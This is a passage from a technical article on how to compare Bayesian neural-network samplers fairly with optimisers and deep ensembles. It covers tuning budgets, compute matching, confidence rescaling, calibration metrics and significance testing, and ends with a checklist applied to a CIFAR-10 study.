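$$\bar g_i+\frac{\lambda\sqrt{v_i}}{\alpha}\,\theta_i=0,$$

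which corresponds to a separate prior variance for each weight:

$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{\alpha}{n\lambda\sqrt{v_i}} .$$

With 50,000 examples, $\alpha=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, the variance is 0.2 for a weight with gradients of about 0.001 and 0.02 for one with gradients of about 0.01. Loshchilov and Hutter prove a version of this equivalence for fixed scaling. In practice, $v_i$ depends on the data and changes throughout training, so these variances do not define a prior that someone could have specified before training.

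They also report Laurence Aitchison's argument that decoupled decay follows from Bayesian filtering, a method for tracking a quantity that changes over time. The argument assumes that the best value of each weight drifts towards zero between steps. This assumption concerns how training proceeds, and it does not make AdamW's end point the MAP estimate of the sampler's posterior.

If a sampler beats AdamW, the cause could be their different regularisation. SGD, or Adam with a penalty that matches the sampler's prior, gives a cleaner test of the effect of the sampler's noise, but a tuned AdamW may be the stronger practical baseline, so a study can report both. Loshchilov and Hutter also found that longer runs need less weight decay, so an optimiser trained for longer to match a sampler needs a new weight decay search.

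### How many trials each method gets

Choi and colleagues chose their search ranges separately for each task after preliminary experiments. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, argue that this hides some of the tuning work. They think each optimiser should come with a single distribution for drawing its hyperparameters on every task. They fitted such distributions to settings that worked well on a suite of tasks, then measured the expected best result on nine tasks after different numbers of random trials.

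Tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most reliable choice at every budget. On classification tasks, it averaged better results than tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters for budgets up to 16 trials. The full search caught up with more trials but remained 2–3% behind on average across the tasks. The SGD variants started about 20% behind learning-rate-only Adam and narrowed the gap to about 10%.

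These results are compatible with Choi and colleagues' finding, because a more flexible optimiser can easily do worse after ten trials even though it couldn't after an unlimited search. Choi and colleagues note that fewer than 20 trials often gave similar results in their final search ranges, but they had already narrowed those ranges.

Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, tested 15 optimisers on eight problems, with tuning budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 trials and four learning-rate schedules. No optimiser was clearly best across the 53,760 runs. Tuning for 50 trials improved the median result by about 3.4% over the default settings, and 75 trials with a suitable schedule improved it by about 5.2%. Trying several optimisers at their defaults worked about as well as tuning one. Differences between optimisers were often no larger than the differences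 from retuning or rerunning the same one.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long an algorithm takes to reach a target result on fixed hardware. The working group behind it blamed stalled progress on the lack of a convincing standard protocol. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes a competition on this benchmark, in which the organisers also tested entries on randomly drawn variants of the tasks to make it harder to succeed by tuning for known problems. Algorithms that tuned themselves competed under separate rules, with a longer time limit.

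### Language-model optimisers

The same problem appears in language-model pretraining, where developers have often claimed that their new optimisers reach a given loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, retested ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. For models of up to about half a billion weights, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the validation loss, and repeated this until no change helped. For the largest models, they extrapolated from the settings that worked best on the smaller models.

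No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Much of the original advantage came from weak baselines. In a widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million weights, raising AdamW's learning rate alone made it up to twice as fast.

Giving every optimiser the same hyperparameters would not have been fair either. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and 0.1 for AdamW. In one test, doubling the learning rate of the Soap optimiser erased its lead over another optimiser. Rankings could also change late in training, as the learning rate fell, so stopping early could identify the wrong optimiser as the best.

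Optimiser rankings can still differ between studies after careful tuning. Semenov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar benchmark and ranked the optimisers differently. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size, because their own batches were several times larger in the most heavily tuned experiments.

Wen and colleagues also found that validation loss followed training loss in roughly the same way for every optimiser. This is further evidence that adaptive methods do not generalise worse as a rule, but it is weak evidence about small datasets. Their longest runs at 1.2 billion weights used 193 billion tokens (pieces of text) from a collection of about four trillion, so the models had little opportunity to memorise repeated examples.

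### The extra settings of a sampler

A sampler has most of an optimiser's hyperparameters and several of its own, including the temperature, the prior variance, the burn-in (the discarded early part of a chain) and the length of each step-size cycle. Trying five values of each of these four multiplies the number of combinations by 625. With a small tuning budget, having more hyperparameters can put the sampler at a disadvantage, as it did the full version of Adam.

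With a large tuning budget, a sampler is almost guaranteed to at least match its own optimiser, because some of its settings make it behave like that optimiser. For example, preconditioned SGLD, which beat RMSprop on MNIST, becomes RMSprop when its temperature is zero. If the search includes temperatures near zero and lets the sampler keep just one network, a thorough search can always find settings that behave almost exactly like the optimiser. A tie after such a search is therefore not evidence that posterior sampling helps.

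Whenever the sampler's prior variance gets a search, the optimiser's weight decay needs one too.

Recent Bayesian work still has this imbalance. Cheng and colleagues tried 8 to 18 combinations of settings for each Bayesian method at each temperature, with temperatures as low as $10^{-7}$. If the temperatures were a factor of ten apart, there were eight of them, and a method with 18 combinations had 144 chances to beat the SGD baseline. Their list of search grids has no entry for SGD. They acknowledge that their tuning budget was limited and that the results may not show any method at its best. Uneven tuning could therefore account for a small lead over SGD.

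### The best of many trials

A larger search also produces a higher best score by luck. Suppose every setting is equally good and scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. This is realistic, since Wilson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 errors varied by 0.14 points for SGD and 0.19 for RMSprop over five starts. If a single score is at most $y$ with probability $F(y)$, the best of $k$ independent scores is at most $y$ with probability $F(y)^k$. Teja S and colleagues use this relation to calculate the expected best result for each budget. For normally distributed scores, it gives the following values.

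| Trials | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 |

A sampler tuned with 20 trials would therefore appear to beat an optimiser tuned with three by about 0.2 points on average, even if the two methods were identical. The advantage is entirely spurious if the researcher uses the same test scores to choose the setting and to report the result. Wenzel and colleagues introduced the same kind of bias in SGD's favour when they used IMDB test data to choose its stopping point.

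Some settings really are better than others. If their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, on top of the 0.2 points of chance, the best of 20 trials scores about 0.37 points higher than the best of three. About 0.11 points of this is luck, which disappears when one retrains the chosen networks and tests them on new data. The other 0.25 or so is real, but it comes from the longer search, and the optimiser could have gained it from a search of the same length. Retesting cannot remove that part, so the two methods need searches of equal size.

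### A tuning protocol

A fair comparison gives the sampler and the optimiser the same number of trials, say 40 each. Every run that tests a temperature, prior variance or cycle length counts as a trial for the sampler, including preliminary runs used to choose the ranges. The optimiser's trials should cover its learning rate, schedule, momentum and weight decay, plus $\epsilon$ if it is Adam. Reporting the expected best score after 5, 10, 20 and 40 trials would show whether the winner depends on the number of trials.

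Researchers should state the range of every hyperparameter and how they drew values from it. The ranges can differ between methods, because a good learning rate for SGD may be useless for Adam. If the best value is at the edge of its range, they should extend the range, count the added trials, and give the other method the same number.

Researchers should make all choices, including when to stop training, using validation data separate from the training and test sets. The validation measure should match the one in the final comparison. Cheng and colleagues selected settings by accuracy and blame this for a spike in the NLL of their Laplace approximation.

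Finally, researchers should fix the chosen settings and train again with fresh random seeds, which set the starting weights, the order of the data and the sampler's noise. Schmidt and colleagues tuned with one seed and then repeated the best setting with ten, which showed that some settings had done well only by chance. Researchers should use the test set once, for the final results, and report the mean and spread over all the new runs. With ten runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 0.09 points, so a lead of 0.2 points would be just over two standard errors.

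## Matching compute, number of networks and metric

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods are tuned equally, because the sampler may average more networks, train for longer, or benefit from a metric that rewards cautious predictions. Any of these can give it a lead unrelated to the posterior.

### A two-by-two design

A researcher can optimise or sample, and can predict with one network or with the average of $M$. That gives four things to measure.

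| | One network | Average of $M$ networks |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise | One optimised network | Deep ensemble |
| Sample | One posterior draw | Posterior average |

Comparing the two entries in the left column tests whether one draw predicts better than one optimised network. Comparing the two in the right column tests whether posterior draws make a better average than separately trained networks. Papers most often compare the posterior average with one optimised network, which changes the training method and the number of networks at once. The difference in score splits into two parts:

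$$\text{posterior average}-\text{one optimised}=(\text{deep ensemble}-\text{one optimised})+(\text{posterior average}-\text{deep ensemble}).$$

The first bracket contains the Jensen gain, which comes from averaging any networks whose predictions differ. Only the second bracket depends on sampling, and without a deep ensemble for comparison, a paper's results cannot separate the two.

The CIFAR-10 results of Sommer and colleagues for a ResNet-18 come close to filling the design. The table gives accuracy and test log-likelihood.

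| | One start | Eight starts |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 85.4%, −0.439 | 90.0%, −0.303 |
| pSMILE | 88.6%, −0.355 | 91.4%, −0.260 |

Ordinary ensembling supplies 4.5 of the 5.9 points of accuracy gained between the top-left and bottom-right entries, so comparing only those two would overstate the sampler's effect. The sampler adds 3.2 points to one network but only 1.4 to an ensemble of eight, because much of what a chain contributes is variety that the ensemble already has.

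Each chain averages 100 draws, so the lower-left entry is not the result for a single draw. The study also lists an "NLL" for each method, 0.451 for the ensemble and 0.390 for pSMILE. These figures are too high to be the losses of the averaged predictions, so they are probably the mean losses of the separate networks. If so, a typical pSMILE draw predicted better than a typical optimised network, though it had also trained for about 10,000 more steps. The figure for SGHMC is 0.494, so its single draws would be worse than the optimised networks even though its averaged predictions were better.

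### Deep ensembles as the baseline

Each member of a deep ensemble trains with its own random starting weights and minibatch order. The members share no information during training, so they can train in parallel.

Ensembles do well because separate runs tend to end in different regions of low loss, called modes, and make different mistakes. Suppose each network's output has an error of variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two networks have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

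$$s^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

Averaging cannot bring the variance below $0.5\,s^2$ when $\rho=0.5$, but three networks are enough to bring it to $0.4\,s^2$ when $\rho=0.1$. Averaging a few independent networks can therefore give lower variance than averaging any number of similar ones, such as draws from a chain that stays in one mode.

Researchers disagree about whether a deep ensemble is itself a form of Bayesian inference. Izmailov and colleagues cite Wilson and Izmailov (2020) for the view that ensembles approximate the posterior average better than many methods called Bayesian, and they tested this against their HMC runs on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of 50 networks and SGLD each chose the same label as HMC on 91.5% of test images, compared with 88.8% for mean-field variational inference and 85.5% for one SGD network. Even separate HMC chains agreed with each other on only 94.0%.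 Results were similar for the average distance from HMC's predicted probabilities, which was 0.115 for the ensemble, 0.110 for SGLD and 0.136 for the variational method. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble beat SGLD on this second measure, but their table has SGLD slightly ahead.

However, Sommer and Rügamer cite Wild and colleagues (2024) to argue that ensembles are a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. They fail, for example, in linear regression with weight decay. The loss has a single minimum, so every member ends there and the ensemble has no spread, while the posterior does. Adding members does not help, because a growing ensemble converges to the distribution of training end points, whether or not it matches the posterior.

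Both claims can be true, since the first is about predictions on one benchmark and the second is about distributions in general. The dispute also doesn't matter much for choosing a baseline, because the same experiment is needed either way. Comparing a sampler with an ensemble tests whether the sampler approximates the posterior more usefully or, if the ensemble doesn't approximate the posterior, whether the sampler's kind of average is better.

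A larger single network is another baseline that papers often omit. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues note in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that ensembles often only match the accuracy of larger individual models. They argue that two other supposed advantages of ensembles, better uncertainty estimates and robustness to changes in the data, also have limits. The same challenge applies to a posterior average. Someone with enough compute to run eight ResNet-18s for each prediction could instead run one network with about 90 million weights.

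### Training compute, prediction compute and storage

"The same compute" can refer to training or to prediction, and published comparisons often match neither. The table gives training compute as the number of passes through the data.

| CIFAR-10 experiment | Training passes | Networks per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wenzel and colleagues, sampler | 1,500 | 27 |
| The same study, SGD | 200 | 1 |
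| Izmailov and colleagues, HMC, three chains | over 60 million | 720 |
| The same study, SGLD, one chain | 10,000 | 900 |
| The same study, cyclical SGHMC, one chain | 10,000 | 180 |
| The same study, deep ensemble | 25,000 | 50 |
| The same study, SGD | 500 | 1 |

HMC used about 2,400 times as many passes as the deep ensemble and 120,000 times as many as one SGD network, but these ratios don't measure the difference in running time. With batches of 80, SGD makes 512 sequential updates per pass, or 256,000 in a full run, while an HMC chain makes one update per pass, or about 20 million in all. An HMC chain is therefore about 40,000 times as long as an SGD run in passes, but about 80 times as long in sequential steps. Izmailov and colleagues could spread each HMC pass over 512 chips and still needed roughly an hour per draw.

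The SGLD and SGHMC rows are better evidence for practical sampling than the HMC row. At $T=1$ and without augmentation, single SGLD chains averaged 89.3% accuracy and cyclical SGHMC chains 89.6%, against 88.5% for the deep ensemble, and both used only 40% of the ensemble's training passes. They averaged more networks, but an ensemble of 50 would gain little from more members, so the extra networks are unlikely to explain a gap of about one point. A preconditioned version of the same sampler reached only 87.5%, so the advantage depends on the sampler.

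Storage usually grows with the number of networks per prediction, but IVON can generate any number of networks from its stored means and variances. Test-time augmentation stores a single network and averages its predictions over flipped and cropped copies of the test image. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) found that on ImageNet this did about as well as a deep ensemble with the same number of evaluations, so it is a demanding baseline for any method whose main claimed advantage is averaging.

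In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Wenzel and colleagues, the sampler's 1,500 passes would be enough to train seven SGD networks for 200 passes each. A fair comparison could average those seven and keep only seven of the sampler's 27 draws, spaced along the run. Training, prediction and storage would then be nearly equal. Keeping all 27 draws would require 27 SGD networks, which need 5,400 passes, so the optimiser would get more training. Running the sampler's own schedule at $T=0$ and saving networks at the same 27 points would match training, prediction and storage exactly and isolate the effect of the noise.

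For methods that start their chains from trained networks, the total compute includes both training and sampling. Sommer and colleagues suggest using about half as much compute for sampling as for the initial training. Eight chains then use about as much compute as training twelve optimised networks, or sixteen if sampling takes as long as training. An ensemble of eight optimised networks is too small a baseline in either case.

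Matching HMC's training compute would take 120,000 SGD networks, which would be pointless. Plotting accuracy against $M$ for both methods is more informative, because it shows whether the posterior average is still more accurate after the ensemble's curve has flattened.

### Rescaling confidence before comparing log-likelihoods

A network can have a poor log-likelihood simply because it is too confident, and one extra number can often correct this. Temperature scaling takes the predicted probabilities, raises them to the power $1/\tau$ and makes them sum to 1 again:

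$$p_\tau(y\mid x)=\frac{\bar p(y\mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}\bar p(y'\mid x)^{1/\tau}} .$$

A $\tau$ above 1 makes every prediction less confident without changing which label is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. This $\tau$ is unrelated to the posterior temperature $T$, which affects which networks a sampler draws.

In the earlier two-class example, more training raised a network's accuracy from 90% to 91% but also raised its cross-entropy from 0.33 to 0.62. Setting $\tau$ to about 3 lowers the network's confidence from 0.999 to 0.91 and its cross-entropy to 0.30. This is slightly better than the 0.33 before the extra training, in line with the small gain in accuracy.

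Ashukha and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at each method's best $\tau$, and they call the log-likelihood at that $\tau$ the calibrated log-likelihood. The data used to choose $\tau$ must be separate from the data used for scoring. Setting aside training images for this would leave the networks with less training data than published ones had. Ashukha and colleagues instead split the test set at random into halves, fit $\tau$ on each half, score the method on the other, and average over five such splits.

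In their experiments, the ranking of methods changed with $\tau$. Adding test-time augmentation to deep ensembles on ImageNet lowered the ordinary log-likelihood but raised the calibrated log-likelihood. Rescaling also reduced several Bayesian methods' lead. On three of their architectures, ordinary networks mostly matched variational inference, dropout and a version of the Laplace approximation.

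The correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 before rescaling and above 0.95 afterwards. A sampler that improves log-likelihood but not accuracy, as on the vision transformer, may therefore lose most of its advantage after rescaling. The uncalibrated score still matters to someone who has no held-out data to fit $\tau$, or who expects the data to change after deployment, so reporting both scores is useful.

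### Stating a result as an ensemble size

A gain of 0.01 in log-likelihood is hard to interpret because its importance depends on the dataset and the network. Ashukha and colleagues convert such gains into a deep ensemble equivalent, the size of the smallest deep ensemble with at least the same calibrated log-likelihood. If ensembles of three and four networks score −0.150 and −0.146 and a sampler scores −0.148, then by linear interpolation the sampler is equivalent to an ensemble of 3.5 networks.

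They applied this to four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation did worst. Methods that collect many networks around one solution did better. Snapshot ensembles and Zhang and colleagues' cyclical SGLD did clearly better than those. For a given number of networks per prediction, deep ensembles generally did best, and most other methods needed dozens of networks to match a deep ensemble of a few.

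This ranking does not show how well the posterior at $T=1$ performs. Wenzel and colleagues report that the variational runs weighted the pull towards the prior by only 0.00001 to 0.001, which corresponds to a very cold posterior. Snapshot ensembles usually beat cyclical SGLD, but they used three times as much training compute for the same number of networks, because they saved one network per cycle while SGLD saved three.

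The measure also depends on how good the ensemble's members are. On one wide ResNet, about 70 Snapshot networks matched 100 independent ones, and Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the independent networks had not trained for long enough. The earlier airfoil result, where it took 35 networks to match one chain, is the same kind of score without the rescaling, and those networks may also have been undertrained.

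### Faults of the calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor basis for ranking methods. It is biased upwards because random differences between confidence and accuracy increase it, whichever direction they go in. If a perfectly calibrated network's 10,000 predictions fall evenly into 20 bins, with about 80% correct in each, its ECE will average about 0.014 instead of zero. With 100 bins it will average about 0.032. The bias also varies between networks, so subtracting one network's score from another's does not remove it.

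ECE measures calibration only for the most probable label. A network that always gives its top label a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, even if it puts the remaining 0.3 on a label that is never correct. Its log loss is infinite, because the correct label has zero probability whenever the top label is wrong. Tuning a model to minimise ECE is also unsafe, since giving every class the same probability achieves that.

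A later version of the measure covers all classes and puts the same number of predictions in each bin. Ashukha and colleagues found that its ranking of methods still changed with the number of bins and the threshold below which it ignores probabilities.

They also warn against scoring methods by how well their uncertainty identifies their own mistakes. Each method makes different mistakes, so the detection problem differs between methods, and one with many obvious errors can score well. Detecting images from another dataset avoids this because the correct answers are the same for every method. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC and the deep ensemble were nearly equal at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images (0.857 and 0.853, where 0.5 is chance). HMC had a clearer lead when the other images were house numbers (0.881 to 0.853).

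### Whether 0.91 is better than 0.90

An accuracy of 0.91 on 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.0029, and one of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.0030. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.0029^2+0.0030^2}\approx0.0041,$$

so a lead of 0.01 is about 2.4 standard errors. But both methods normally fail on many of the same images. A paired test, like the earlier calculation for MNIST, ignores these shared mistakes and gives a lead of $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ standard errors, where $b$ and $c$ count the images that only the first or only the second method gets wrong. For methods with 1,000 and 900 mistakes, this gives the following values.

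| Mistakes in common | Only the first wrong | Only the second wrong | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 910 | 810 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 500 | 400 | 3.3 |
| 700 | 300 | 200 | 4.5 |
| 800 | 200 | 100 | 5.8 |

The top row is the independent case. Pairing therefore makes the same lead more convincing, and it only requires saving each method's predictions. For log-likelihood, the standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of the per-image differences in log probability, divided by $\sqrt{10{,}000}$.

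Pairing the methods' predictions on each test image doesn't make small leads statistically significant. On Imagenette, which has 3,925 test images, pSMILE's accuracy was 77.3% and the deep ensemble's was 76.9%, a difference of about 17 images. That difference would reach 1.96 standard errors only if the methods shared about 860 of the roughly 900 mistakes each made, which is implausible.

The random seed can also change the result. The SGD networks in Izmailov and colleagues' study varied by 1.14 points between runs, about as much as HMC's lead over the deep ensemble. The ensemble varied by only 0.10 points, because averaging 50 networks removes most of the variation between seeds. Comparisons of single networks therefore need many more repeated runs than comparisons of ensembles.

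Extra seeds reduce only the uncertainty from training. Suppose the paired standard error from the choice of test images is 0.22 points, as in the row with 700 shared mistakes, and the difference between methods has a standard deviation of 0.26 points across runs. With four runs of each method, the total standard error is about $\sqrt{0.22^2+0.26^2/4}\approx0.26$ points. With a hundred runs it is still about 0.22, because every run uses the same test images. When a sampler starts from the ensemble's own members, it is also better to take the difference within each run before averaging, so that a lucky set of starting networks helps both methods equally.

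### A checklist

These checks apply to any paper that compares sampling with optimisation. The right-hand column applies them to Sommer and colleagues' comparison of pSMILE with a deep ensemble, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is there a deep ensemble as well as a single optimised network? | Yes, with eight members. |
| Do both methods use the same prior or matching weight decay? | No. The sampler has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, and the ensemble uses AdamW. |
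| Did both get the same amount of tuning? | Unclear. The samplers' step sizes came from a grid spanning five or six orders of magnitude. |
| Is the optimised network about as good as similar ones elsewhere? | No. It reaches 85.4%, against 94.8% for Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18, which had a different training recipe. |
| Is training compute equal? | No. The sampler takes about twice as long in total. |
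| Are prediction compute and storage equal? | No. The sampler uses 800 networks and the ensemble eight. |
| Are log-likelihoods compared after rescaling confidence? | No. |
| Is the lead larger than the variation from test images and seeds? | Yes. The unrounded lead of 1.4 points is 3.4 standard errors even without pairing, and the scores vary by 0.24 points or less between runs. |

The lead in accuracy is therefore real for these training runs, but its cause is uncertain. An ensemble of sixteen networks would match the training compute. A stricter control would continue each of the eight AdamW runs for the sampler's 15,000 steps, save 100 networks from each at the same points, and average all 800. If pSMILE still did better after rescaling both methods' confidence, longer training and a larger average could not explain its lead.
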